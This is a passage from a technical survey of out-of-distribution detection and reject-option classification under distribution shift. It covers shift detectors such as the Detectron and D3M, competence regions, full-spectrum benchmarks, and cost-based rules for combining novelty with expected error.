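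Labels for a few inputs can help separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then checked the original model on the inputs that looked most clearly new. This requires someone who can label those inputs. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues instead reproduce a detected shift on data that already have labels and measure the model's performance there. The same shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, so they model the two causes separately.

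### Looking for disagreement

The Detectron is meant to detect harmful covariate shift without new labels (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*). It takes a trained classifier and a small set of new inputs, then trains a second classifier of the same type to fit the original training data but disagree with the first on as many of the new inputs as possible. This should be difficult if the training data determine the labels of the new inputs. If it is easy, the original predictions depend on extrapolation in the model-based sense.

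Fitting the training data has priority because each disagreement on one of the N new inputs has a weight of only 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. The method then removes the inputs on which the classifier disagreed and trains another on the rest, up to a total of five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagreed with the original.

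The classifiers can disagree somewhat even without a shift, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times with sets of the same size from the original distribution. They flag a shift if the disagreement on the new set is above the 95th percentile of those 100 results. A variant compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities instead of their disagreement.

The experiments used tissue images from a different hospital, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and heart-disease records from different health systems. All three shifts reduced accuracy. The table gives the share of 10-input and 50-input sets in which each method detected the shift, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell old inputs from new ones, and the ensemble consists of ordinary classifiers not trained to disagree.

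| Method | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 | CIFAR, 10 | CIFAR, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

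The Detectron's advantage was largest with ten tissue images. With 50 heart-disease records, the classifier two-sample test did almost as well as the Detectron's entropy version and better than its disagreement version.

The result depends on which classifiers the designers allow. In an example from Ginsberg (2023), *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. Linear classifiers that fit the training data can't disagree, even on distant inputs. Quadratic ones disagree on distant inputs but not on nearby ones, and more flexible ones disagree on both. A model class that is too simple can therefore hide a harmful shift, while one that is too flexible can produce a false alarm.

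The Detectron's loss function also has a flaw when there are more than two classes. It rewards a classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all the alternatives to the original label, which may leave each alternative less probable than the original. Suppose there are five classes and, at some input, disagreeing counts twice as much as agreeing. The loss is lowest when the original label has a probability of 1/3 and each alternative has 1/6, so the classifier still predicts the original label. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that minimizing this loss can fail to maximize disagreement, and proposed a corrected loss. On heart-disease records with five classes, the corrected loss raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 for sets of ten.

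A later method, D3M, avoids retraining and doesn't need the original data after deployment. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give the model's last layer a probability distribution over possible outputs and measure how much samples from it disagree with the average prediction. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it on later ones. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. But D3M was erratic on small sets. With 50 heart-disease records, its detection rate averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33 across runs.

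*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader range of harmless shifts. It studies models that take a whole table of training data as input and predict new rows without further training. Seven of its 14 shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven counted as harmless. A nearest-neighbor detector gave a false alarm every time on five of the harmless shifts, including a set of income records on which the model was 9.4 points more accurate than before. The paper's own method, which also trains for disagreement, raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the harmless shifts, using the better of its two versions for each shift. It nearly always gave a false alarm on two others.

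No detector that relies only on features can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Under covariate shift, a model's accuracy changes only if inputs become more or less common in the region where it makes mistakes. Suppose that region contains 10% of the inputs. The mix of inputs within the other 90% could change greatly without affecting accuracy, but a detector that can't locate the mistakes would still respond to the change.

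## Which shifted inputs can a model safely accept?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should ever abstain when an input's true class is one of its training classes. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals, including elephants, might be given a pencil sketch of an elephant. Some researchers think the model should predict a label because the correct one is among its classes. Others think it should abstain if it is likely to get the sketch wrong.

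### The case for accepting every known class

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should reject new classes but treat covariate-shifted inputs as in distribution. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a test for this, on the grounds that a model should still recognize a dog in a blurry picture. *COOkeD* (2025) also counts these inputs as in distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them.

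The best argument for this view is that new conditions are too common for a model to reject them all. Li and colleagues mention images from different hospitals, lane markings in different cities and speakers with different accents. A diagnostic model that abstained on every image from a new scanner would be useless at a second hospital. Abstaining can also hide a weakness that better training would fix. The full-spectrum rule also gives researchers a fixed target, because retraining a model doesn't change an image's class.

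### The case for rejecting some of them

One argument for the second view is that a shift can destroy the information a model needs. Suppose heavy blur makes a handwritten 3 and 8 look identical. The blurred copies keep their labels in the data set, but if the two digits are equally common, no model can be right on them more than half the time. With a rejection loss of 0.1, a model should abstain.

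A model can also be unreliable when the input still contains the information needed for a correct prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The model's predictions may be unsafe even if a person can interpret the night images easily. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the risks and the right response can differ even between shifts of the same type.

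The line between a known class and a new one isn't always clear either. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat could count as a new class or as an unfamiliar kind of animal.

Supporters of the second view often test for failure detection, where the model should accept only the inputs it classifies correctly. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 100 sketches of known classes and rejects exactly those 40. All 40 rejections count as false alarms in a full-spectrum test, but none do in a failure-detection test.

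Chow's rule supports the second view because it depends on the expected loss at an input, not on the type of shift. Full-spectrum recognition is a sensible goal for training, but a reject option has to work with the model as trained.

### Competence regions

*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) tested on a large scale whether a novelty score can pick out the shifted inputs that a model gets right. For a score s and a threshold α, the competence region is the set of inputs with s(x) ≤ α. With a useful score, accuracy in this region should fall steadily as α rises, because each increase admits harder inputs.

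In one example, a classifier trained on photographs, art and sketches was tested on cartoons. It correctly classified all nine of the cartoons with the lowest nearest-neighbor scores, but only two of the nine with the highest.

The full study used six image data sets, each with several environments. The researchers held out one environment at a time for testing, which gave 32 tasks. They trained nine classifiers for each task. Three used different network architectures with ordinary training, and six used methods meant to make networks robust to new environments, including the variance version of risk extrapolation. The researchers tested nine novelty scores on each of the 288 networks, for a total of 2,592 experiments.

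They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data from the training environments. The table gives results for two of the scores. "Gain" is how many percentage points accuracy in the new environment rises when the model rejects inputs that score above the threshold. "Gap" is accuracy on the accepted inputs minus accuracy in the training environments. Every figure is a median over tasks and classifiers.

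| Data set | Neighbors: gain | Gap | Coverage | Softmax: gain | Gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 | 0 | 66% | 7 | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | −13 | 82% | 8 | −12 | 84% |
| VLCS | 2 | −9 | 87% | 2 | −10 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | 32 | −8 | 37% | 4 | −38 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | −6 | 85% | 3 | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 0 | 28% | 4 | 0 | 60% |

The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. The nearest-neighbor score raised accuracy by 32 points while keeping 37% of the images, but accuracy was still 8 points lower than at the training locations. The softmax score kept 85% of the images and raised accuracy by only 4 points. Results varied widely between tasks and classifiers. For the nearest-neighbor score on TerraIncognita, the 90% interval was 12 to 51 points for the accuracy gain and 13% to 52% for the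 share of images kept.

Which score is better depends on the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose a classifier is right on 450 of 1,000 images from a new location, and each score performs as in the table. With the nearest-neighbor score, the model accepts 370 images, gets about 85 of them wrong and discards about 165 correct predictions. With the softmax score, it accepts 850 images, gets about 434 wrong and discards about 34 correct predictions. If an error has a loss of 1, the nearest-neighbor score is better when a rejection has a loss of less than about 0.73.

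Part of the difference comes from where the threshold is set. On TerraIncognita, ViM gained 28 points at 41% coverage, while the largest class score gained 5 points at 85%. But when Müller and colleagues varied the threshold, the two scores gave similar accuracy at the same coverage.

The threshold can reject more images than necessary, as it did on SVIRO, a set of images of car interiors. Accuracy in a new car was only about 4 points lower than in the training cars, yet the nearest-neighbor score rejected 72% of the images. The softmax score achieved the same gain in accuracy while accepting more than twice as many images.

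On the accepted inputs, none of the six robust training methods was consistently and significantly more accurate than ordinary training. They had no clear advantage without rejection either, so the experiment can't show whether a network that generalizes better would also have a better competence region.

The feature-based scores had a clearer advantage when the researchers added images of new classes, up to 25% of the test set. The gain in accuracy then rose most for ViM, because it kept more of the new classes out of the competence region. The softmax score and the largest class score excluded fewer of them. A score that works well for known classes in a new environment may therefore be a poor choice if new classes also appear there.

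### Choosing a threshold by predicted accuracy

The 95th percentile has no direct connection to accuracy, so Müller and colleagues also tried to choose a threshold that would preserve the accuracy of the training environments. They used data from those environments to estimate

q(s) = P(the model is wrong | its novelty score is s)

and required that q never fall as s rises. The model accepts an input if q(s) is at most 1 − A, where A is its accuracy in the training environments. If A is 90%, for example, every accepted input has a predicted error rate of 10% or less. If the estimates are right, the average error on accepted inputs can't exceed 10%.

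With ViM, this threshold preserved accuracy in most of the new environments, but the model accepted only a small share of inputs. With the largest class score, the model accepted more inputs but often missed the accuracy target, notably on TerraIncognita. In a few environments, accuracy fell well below the target, and the researchers call the approach tentative.

The method assumes that q(s) stays the same in a new environment, which can be false even under pure covariate shift, because different kinds of input can have the same score. Suppose that, among photographs with a certain score, a wildlife classifier gets 2% of day photographs and 42% of night photographs wrong. In training, 85% of the photographs with this score are from the day, so their error rate is 8% and the model accepts them. At a new location, only 5% are from the day, so the error rate rises to 40% and the threshold no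 longer gives the intended accuracy.

### New classes and new styles

A detector that responds strongly to style will reject images of known classes that the model can still recognize. Testing this requires images of new classes in a familiar style, which many benchmarks don't provide. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this purpose from 31,807 photographs in 637 classes, collected in the same way as the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They removed classes that overlapped with the standard ones and some that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

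They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors in three tests. In the first, the detector should separate new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the second, it should separate new classes from sketches of known classes. In the third, a failure-detection test, it should accept correctly classified sketches and reject both misclassified sketches and new classes.

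| Score | New classes vs. photographs | New classes vs. sketches | Failure detection with sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.709 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.647 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.472 |

In the second comparison, the nearest-neighbor score ranked a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new class in about 74% of pairs. A threshold that rejects most new classes would therefore reject even more of the sketches. Many of those rejections would be mistakes. In the third comparison, the score did slightly worse than chance at separating correctly classified sketches from inputs the model should reject.

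Sketches might be less similar to the training images than the new classes are. To check, Yang and colleagues used features from a separate network to compare new classes with ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions of known classes) at matched distances from ImageNet. At similar distances, energy and ViM still detected the renditions more readily than the new classes.

A small change to an image can greatly change its out-of-distribution score without affecting the prediction. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence. But ViM, which had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

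Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on training. Yang and colleagues applied the detectors to networks with random weights, for which no image should be familiar or novel. The detectors still tended to label blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar. They were close to chance at detecting the new classes.

The softmax score was the best of the nine in every failure-detection test. More elaborate scores sometimes looked slightly better at detecting new classes. For example, the largest class score had an AUROC of 0.805 at distinguishing new classes from ordinary photographs, against 0.798 for softmax. Its advantage came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, not from ranking new classes as more novel. A reject option should instead rank misclassified photographs as less familiar, so that the model abstains on them.

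### Full-spectrum scores in 2026

Newer detectors still have trouble with shifted images of known classes. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report both standard and full-spectrum results in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the full-spectrum test for ImageNet-200, which adds corrupted photographs, renditions in other styles, and a newer collection of photographs to the in-distribution images.

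The table compares three methods. ASH removes the smaller features of an input and amplifies the rest before computing the energy score. Ranked activation shift, which Guglielmo and Masana propose, keeps the order of an input's features but replaces their values with a typical profile from the training data. All figures are AUROCs averaged over five sets of new classes.

| Method | ImageNet-200, standard | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, full-spectrum |
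|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.875 | 0.590 | 0.840 | 0.667 |
| ASH | 0.905 | 0.672 | 0.897 | 0.763 |
| Ranked activation shift | 0.895 | 0.636 | 0.866 | 0.703 |

ASH had the highest average full-spectrum AUROC of more than 20 methods on both data sets, but its AUROC was still 0.13 to 0.23 lower than in the standard test. On the hardest set of new classes for ImageNet-200, energy and ranked activation shift both had AUROCs below 0.5.

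These results are discouraging if the goal is to reject only new classes. They are harder to interpret for a reject option because, under full-spectrum AUROC, the model should accept every shifted image of a known class. If the classifier misclassifies many of those images, rejecting them would prevent some errors, even though the metric counts those rejections as false alarms.

### Harmful marks that detectors miss

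Detectors can also accept covariate shifts that make a model less accurate. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tests whether detectors miss objects that look unlike the part of an image a classifier relies on. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

The study covered 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings in total, on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts. The researchers labeled 11,355 images by the color of the ink or other marks in them. For the skin task, they trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using photographs without such marks, and then tested the detectors on photographs with ink or color charts. A mark doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so adding one is a covariate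 shift.

Most methods detected marks better when their color was close to that of the reddish lesions. On the skin photographs, AUROC for marks of other colors was lower by an average of 7.1 points with feature-based methods and 1.5 points with methods that use the classifier's outputs or last hidden layer. Digitally recoloring the charts produced the same pattern, so it wasn't just due to which photographs contained which color.

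A test on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect. The researchers trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they trained new networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the score detected dark squares better.

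Ink marks that were harder to detect could still be harmful. Classification accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on skin photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. The drop in accuracy for each ink color was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis score detected that color. This correlation is based on only a handful of colors, but it gives little reason to use the score as a measure of harm.

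One cause seems to be that color differences often lie along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score discounts differences in those directions. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to color narrowed the gap for several methods. The researchers found these directions using photographs with color charts and then tested their removal on ink, so the correction requires examples of a similar shift. Random color changes during training had mixed effects, and strong ones reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points.

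### Abstaining as images get worse

Gradually increasing a shift shows whether a model abstains more as its predictions get worse. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. Their novelty score was the disagreement in an ensemble of 16 classifiers, half of which they trained on slightly perturbed images. They chose a threshold that gave about 95% accuracy on a validation set of clean and deliberately perturbed images, then kept it fixed.

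| Severity | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images | Coverage | AUROC, corrupted vs. clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 64.9% | 0.591 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 57.4% | 0.648 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 97.7% | 50.1% | 0.695 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 96.5% | 42.1% | 0.742 |
| 5 | 69.7% | 93.6% | 32.1% | 0.797 |

As the corruption got worse, the model accepted fewer images, and its accuracy on those it accepted stayed above 93%. The same threshold rejected 86% of CIFAR-100 images and 90% of photographs of house numbers, all from new classes.

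But the averages in the table imply that about three quarters of the predictions the model rejected at severity 1, the mildest level, were correct, as were more than half at severity 5. At severity 1, it rejected about 27 correct predictions for every 100 images to reduce the number of errors from about 9 to fewer than 1. That could be worthwhile if an error is very harmful, but not if a rejection is half as bad as an error.

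Current scores therefore only partly separate the shifts a model handles from those it doesn't. Rejecting the highest-scoring inputs usually raises accuracy in a new environment, sometimes by a lot. But the same rule can discard most inputs from an environment where the model does well, or accept images with a purple ink mark that makes the classifier much less accurate. Without labels from the new environment, designers can't tell from the score which of these will happen.

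## How should novelty and expected error be combined?

A deployed model may receive ambiguous inputs from known classes as well as inputs from new classes, and it needs one rule for rejecting both. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best rule for the ideal case where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution densities are known. The rule scores each input by adding the prediction's expected loss, assuming the input is in-distribution, to a multiple of the input's likelihood ratio (its out-of-distribution density divided by its in-distribution density).

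### The cost model

Suppose that a share π of inputs is OOD, with density p_O(x), and that the rest are in distribution, with density p_I(x). Predicting on an in-distribution input has the usual loss ℓ(y, h(x)), and the other outcomes have fixed costs:

- ε₁ for rejecting an in-distribution input
- ε₂ for predicting on an OOD input
- ε₃ for correctly rejecting an OOD input

A correct rejection can still incur a loss, for example because a specialist has to look at the scan, but ε₃ must be lower than ε₂.

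Let r(x) be the smallest expected loss that a prediction can achieve on an in-distribution input at x, and let g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x) be the likelihood ratio. Weighting each cost by how often it occurs at x gives

cost of predicting = (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂

cost of rejecting = (1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃

As with Chow's rule, the model should take the cheaper action at each input. Subtracting π p_O(x) ε₃ from both costs and dividing by (1 − π) p_I(x) shows that it should predict if

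r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < ε₁

Where p_I(x) is zero, the likelihood ratio g(x) is infinite and the model rejects. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are π/(1 − π) · g(x). The table shows the rejection rule applied to three inputs, with ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ − ε₃ = 1 and π = 0.1, so g(x) has a weight of 1/9.

| Input | r(x) | g(x) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.11 | Accept |
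| Unusual | 0.05 | 3 | 0.38 | Reject as novel |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | Reject as ambiguous |

The model rejects the unusual input even though the probability that it is OOD is only 25% (odds of 1 to 3). If ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.29 for predicting and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for rejecting.

Two separate filters would not give the same decisions as the combined score. With these costs, a filter for ambiguity would reject inputs with r(x) above 0.2, and a filter for novelty would reject those with g(x) above 1.8. An input with r(x) = 0.12 and g(x) = 0.9 passes both, but its combined score is 0.22, so the model should reject it.

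If π is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's. If r(x) is the same everywhere, it ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio alone. Otherwise it needs both r(x) and the likelihood ratio, and a classifier's confidence can't replace the likelihood ratio. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, but foxes also appear in deployment. One photograph has probabilities of 45% for cat, 45% for dog and 10% for fox, and another has 19%, 1% and 80%. A classifier that divides the probability between cats and dogs gives its top class 50% for the first photograph and 95% for the second, so a confidence threshold would reject the first before the second, which is probably a fox. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, proved that in some cases of this kind, no confidence threshold matches the best rule.

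### Limits instead of costs

As in the case without OOD inputs, designers can set limits instead of costs. For example, they might require the model to accept at least 80% of in-distribution inputs and at most 10% of OOD ones, and then minimize the selective risk on the in-distribution inputs it accepts. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule still has the form

accept if r(x) + μ g(x) < λ

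where the limits determine μ and λ. Part of the proof is an exchange argument. If a rule accepted one input and rejected another with lower r(x) and lower g(x), shifting some acceptance from the one to the other would reduce the risk without breaking either limit. The same form is optimal if designers require that a minimum share of the accepted inputs be in distribution.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give an explicit weight for a related problem. The model must accept at least a share t of in-distribution inputs, and it minimizes 1 − α times its selective risk plus α times the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The weight on g(x) is then μ = αt/(1 − α), which is 0.9 if α = 0.5 and t = 0.9. With that weight, the ordinary input in the table scores 0.50, the unusual one 2.75 and the ambiguous one 0.39, so the ambiguous input is now the most acceptable. A novelty score with a fixed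 ranking therefore can't be best for every choice of weights.

### Pairing existing scores

In practice, designers know neither r(x) nor g(x). Franc and colleagues suggest replacing each with an existing score and choosing the weight and threshold on validation data that include OOD inputs. They used one minus the softmax probability for expected error, and either the nearest-neighbor score or ViM for novelty.

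The tests of these pairs used CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Each method had to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images and at most 21% of CIFAR-100 images.

| Score | Error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.676% | 0.871 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.665% | 0.896 |
| ViM | 1.232% | 0.872 |
| Nearest neighbors + softmax | 0.652% | 0.896 |
| ViM + softmax | 0.676% | 0.879 |

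The gains were small. Adding the softmax score to the nearest-neighbor score prevented about one error per 8,000 accepted images. ViM improved a lot when paired with softmax, but the pair had the same error rate as softmax alone. The pairs also had little room to do better, because the researchers set the 21% limit to the highest rate among the methods they compared.

SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, which increases the estimated error of inputs that look novel. If the estimated error is close to zero, multiplying it has little effect, so SIRC can accept a very novel input that the classifier labels with high confidence. Adding the scores lets the model reject such an input on novelty alone.

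### Estimating the likelihood ratio

In-distribution data contain no information about p_O(x), and pairing existing scores doesn't change that. Franc and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn a nearly optimal rule from in-distribution data alone if it has to work for every possible pair of distributions. Two OOD distributions may require opposite decisions at the same input, and the training data would look the same in both cases.

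Unlabeled inputs from deployment can supply the missing information. Suppose that a share q of them is OOD and that designers train a second classifier to tell them apart from an equal number of in-distribution inputs. At x, the odds that an input came from deployment are

(1 − q) + q · g(x)

If q = 0.5 and the classifier estimates odds of 2, then g(x) = (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3. The deployment inputs don't need OOD labels, but the designers need to estimate q. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2023 paper, averages the estimated odds over inputs that are clearly in distribution, where g(x) is zero and the odds equal 1 − q. Franc and colleagues estimate q while training the second classifier.

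The share can be misleading if the distributions overlap. Suppose half of the bike model's deployment days are in winter, but 40% of winter days have exactly the same mix of weather as autumn. Then only 30% of the deployment days come from a mix that autumn lacks, so the estimate of q would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. This may be harmless for a reject option, because the model has autumn records for the overlapping days.

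Adding the two scores made a large difference when the likelihood ratio was estimated well. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier and deployment data that were half OOD. At each acceptance rate for ImageNet images, they took the mean of the error rate on accepted ImageNet images and the share of OOD images accepted. The table shows the average of this mean over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets.

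| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.5% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio | 14.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Both, combined by SIRC | 14.3% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Both, added | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

Much of this gain depended on the estimated ratio. With existing novelty scores instead, SIRC sometimes did better than the sum. On NINCO, the best result was 13.0% for SIRC and 13.4% for the sum. The OOD images in the deployment data used for the estimate also came from the same collections as the test images, an advantage that designers may not have.

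### When the OOD inputs are not the expected ones

Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens without that advantage. They trained on CIFAR-100, and half of their test images were OOD. One version of their method uses only in-distribution data and replaces the likelihood ratio with an existing score. Another estimates the ratio from unlabeled mixed data. The table shows the area under a curve that plots a combined penalty against the share of rejected inputs, and lower is again better. The penalty gives a weight of 0.25 to errors and 0.75 to accepted OOD images. The residual score is ViM without its energy term.

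| OOD test images | Softmax | SIRC with residual | Sum with residual | Ratio from matching mixture | Ratio from other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.315 |
| Scenes | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.182 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.292 |

With a matching mixture, the method did well on all three test sets even though only 10% of the unlabeled images were OOD. In the last column, 90% were OOD, but they came from a general collection of photographs. Training on them taught the model to reject scenes, which are also photographs, but left it slightly worse than plain softmax on house numbers.

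An existing score can also be a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. Adding a score based on the size of an input's features improved on softmax for every OOD set on CIFAR-100, but made results worse for all eight sets on ImageNet. The residual score gave the best results for five of those eight sets but did worse than softmax on the other three. The scale of such a score is also arbitrary, so a weight that suits a likelihood ratio may be much too large or too small for the score that replaces it.

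In the cost model, a wrong guess about π also changes decisions. If r(x) = 0.05, with the same costs as before, the model accepts inputs with g(x) below 1.35 when π is 10%, but below about 15 when π is 1%. A designer who assumed 10% when the truth was 1% would reject many inputs that the model should accept, including the unusual one in the first table. Setting limits on the two acceptance rates avoids this problem, because neither rate depends on π. But the designer then doesn't control what share of the accepted inputs is OOD. If a model accepts 90% of in-distribution inputs and 10% of OOD ones, about 1% of the inputs it accepts are OOD when π is 10%, and 10% are OOD when π is 50%.

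These methods are still hard to compare because researchers usually evaluate error detection and OOD detection separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes evaluating them together as under-explored.

### When a prediction on an OOD input can be right

The cost model assigns a loss of ε₂ to any prediction on an OOD input, whether it is right or wrong. This is reasonable for new classes but not under covariate shift, where the prediction may well be right.

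The derivation shows what should change. Suppose that rejecting costs ε for every input, and replace ε₂ with the expected loss of a prediction at x in the new distribution. Under pure covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same in both distributions, so this expected loss is r(x) again. The cost of predicting becomes

[(1 − π) p_I(x) + π p_O(x)] · r(x)

and the cost of rejecting is the same bracket times ε. The likelihood ratio drops out, and the model should predict if r(x) < ε, which is Chow's rule. The unusual input in the first table, with r(x) = 0.05, would then be one to accept.

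If novelty is irrelevant once the expected error r(x) is known, it can matter under covariate shift only because the model's estimate of r(x) is unreliable where training data are sparse. A rule for covariate shift should therefore measure how much the lack of data increases the model's error.

### Abstaining where regret is high

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose such a rule. A model's regret at an input is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true relation between input and label. The regret itself is unknown, so the model averages over the relations that remain plausible given the training data D, weighting each by its probability:

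T(x, D) = A(x, D) + E(x, D)

Here T is the expected loss of the model's prediction, A is the expected loss of the best predictor, and E is the expected regret. Researchers call A aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind can't remove, and E epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. If the penalty for abstaining is δ and the penalty for predicting is the regret, the model should abstain at inputs x where E(x, D) > δ.

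If two equally weighted plausible models give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.5, so T is 0.5 under 0/1 loss. If either model were true, predicting with it would give an error rate of only 0.01, so A is 0.01 and E is 0.49. If both models give "cat" a probability of 0.5, T is again 0.5, but E is zero. With δ = 0.1, the classifier abstains in the first case and predicts in the second, where even perfect knowledge of the relation would not improve the guess. Chow's rule, applied to the averaged probabilities, gives the same decision in both cases.

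For other losses, E matches familiar measures of disagreement. With squared loss, it is the variance of the plausible models' mean predictions. With log loss, it is the entropy-based disagreement score used for ensembles.

For the bike model, suppose that the designers fit a straight line to 100 autumn days, with an average temperature of 12 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. Daily rentals vary around the line with a standard deviation of 200. If the designers have no strong prior beliefs about the line, the expected regret at temperature t is

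E = 200² · (1 + (t − 12)²/25) / 100

The regret is 400 at 12 degrees and about 5,600 at −6 degrees, a 14-fold increase. The total expected loss rises only from 40,400 to about 45,600, because most of it is ordinary variation in rentals. A threshold on regret could therefore easily distinguish the two days, while one on total loss hardly would.

A regret of 5,600 corresponds to a typical gap of 75 rentals between the fitted line and the true one. The calculation assumes that the true relation is a straight line, but a line that fits the autumn data well can forecast a negative number of rentals in a hard frost. If none of the plausible relations is close to the truth, the estimated regret can be far too low.

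Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on simulated cubic curves, where they could calculate everything exactly. Across 3,000 trials for each size of training set, ranking inputs by E gave the lowest average regret on accepted inputs. With little training data, ranking by T did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. They leave real-world tasks, which need approximations such as ensembles, to future research.

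Whether low regret is the right goal depends on why the model abstains. If it passes inputs to someone with the same information and more training data, sending them an unpredictable case gains nothing. But a doctor making a diagnosis could order another test, so abstaining on an ambiguous case may still be worthwhile. Designers can also limit both quantities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score is then a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts.

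Regret can be zero even when an input belongs to a new class. If a fox appears and the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the best predictor limited to those labels is wrong too. A designer who expects both new classes and covariate shift could, in principle, replace r(x) with T(x, D) in the original rule and keep the likelihood ratio for new classes only. The model would then abstain on a fox because it probably belongs to a new class, and on an unusual cat only if the expected loss is too high.

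## Why can a detector with a high AUROC abstain on the wrong inputs?

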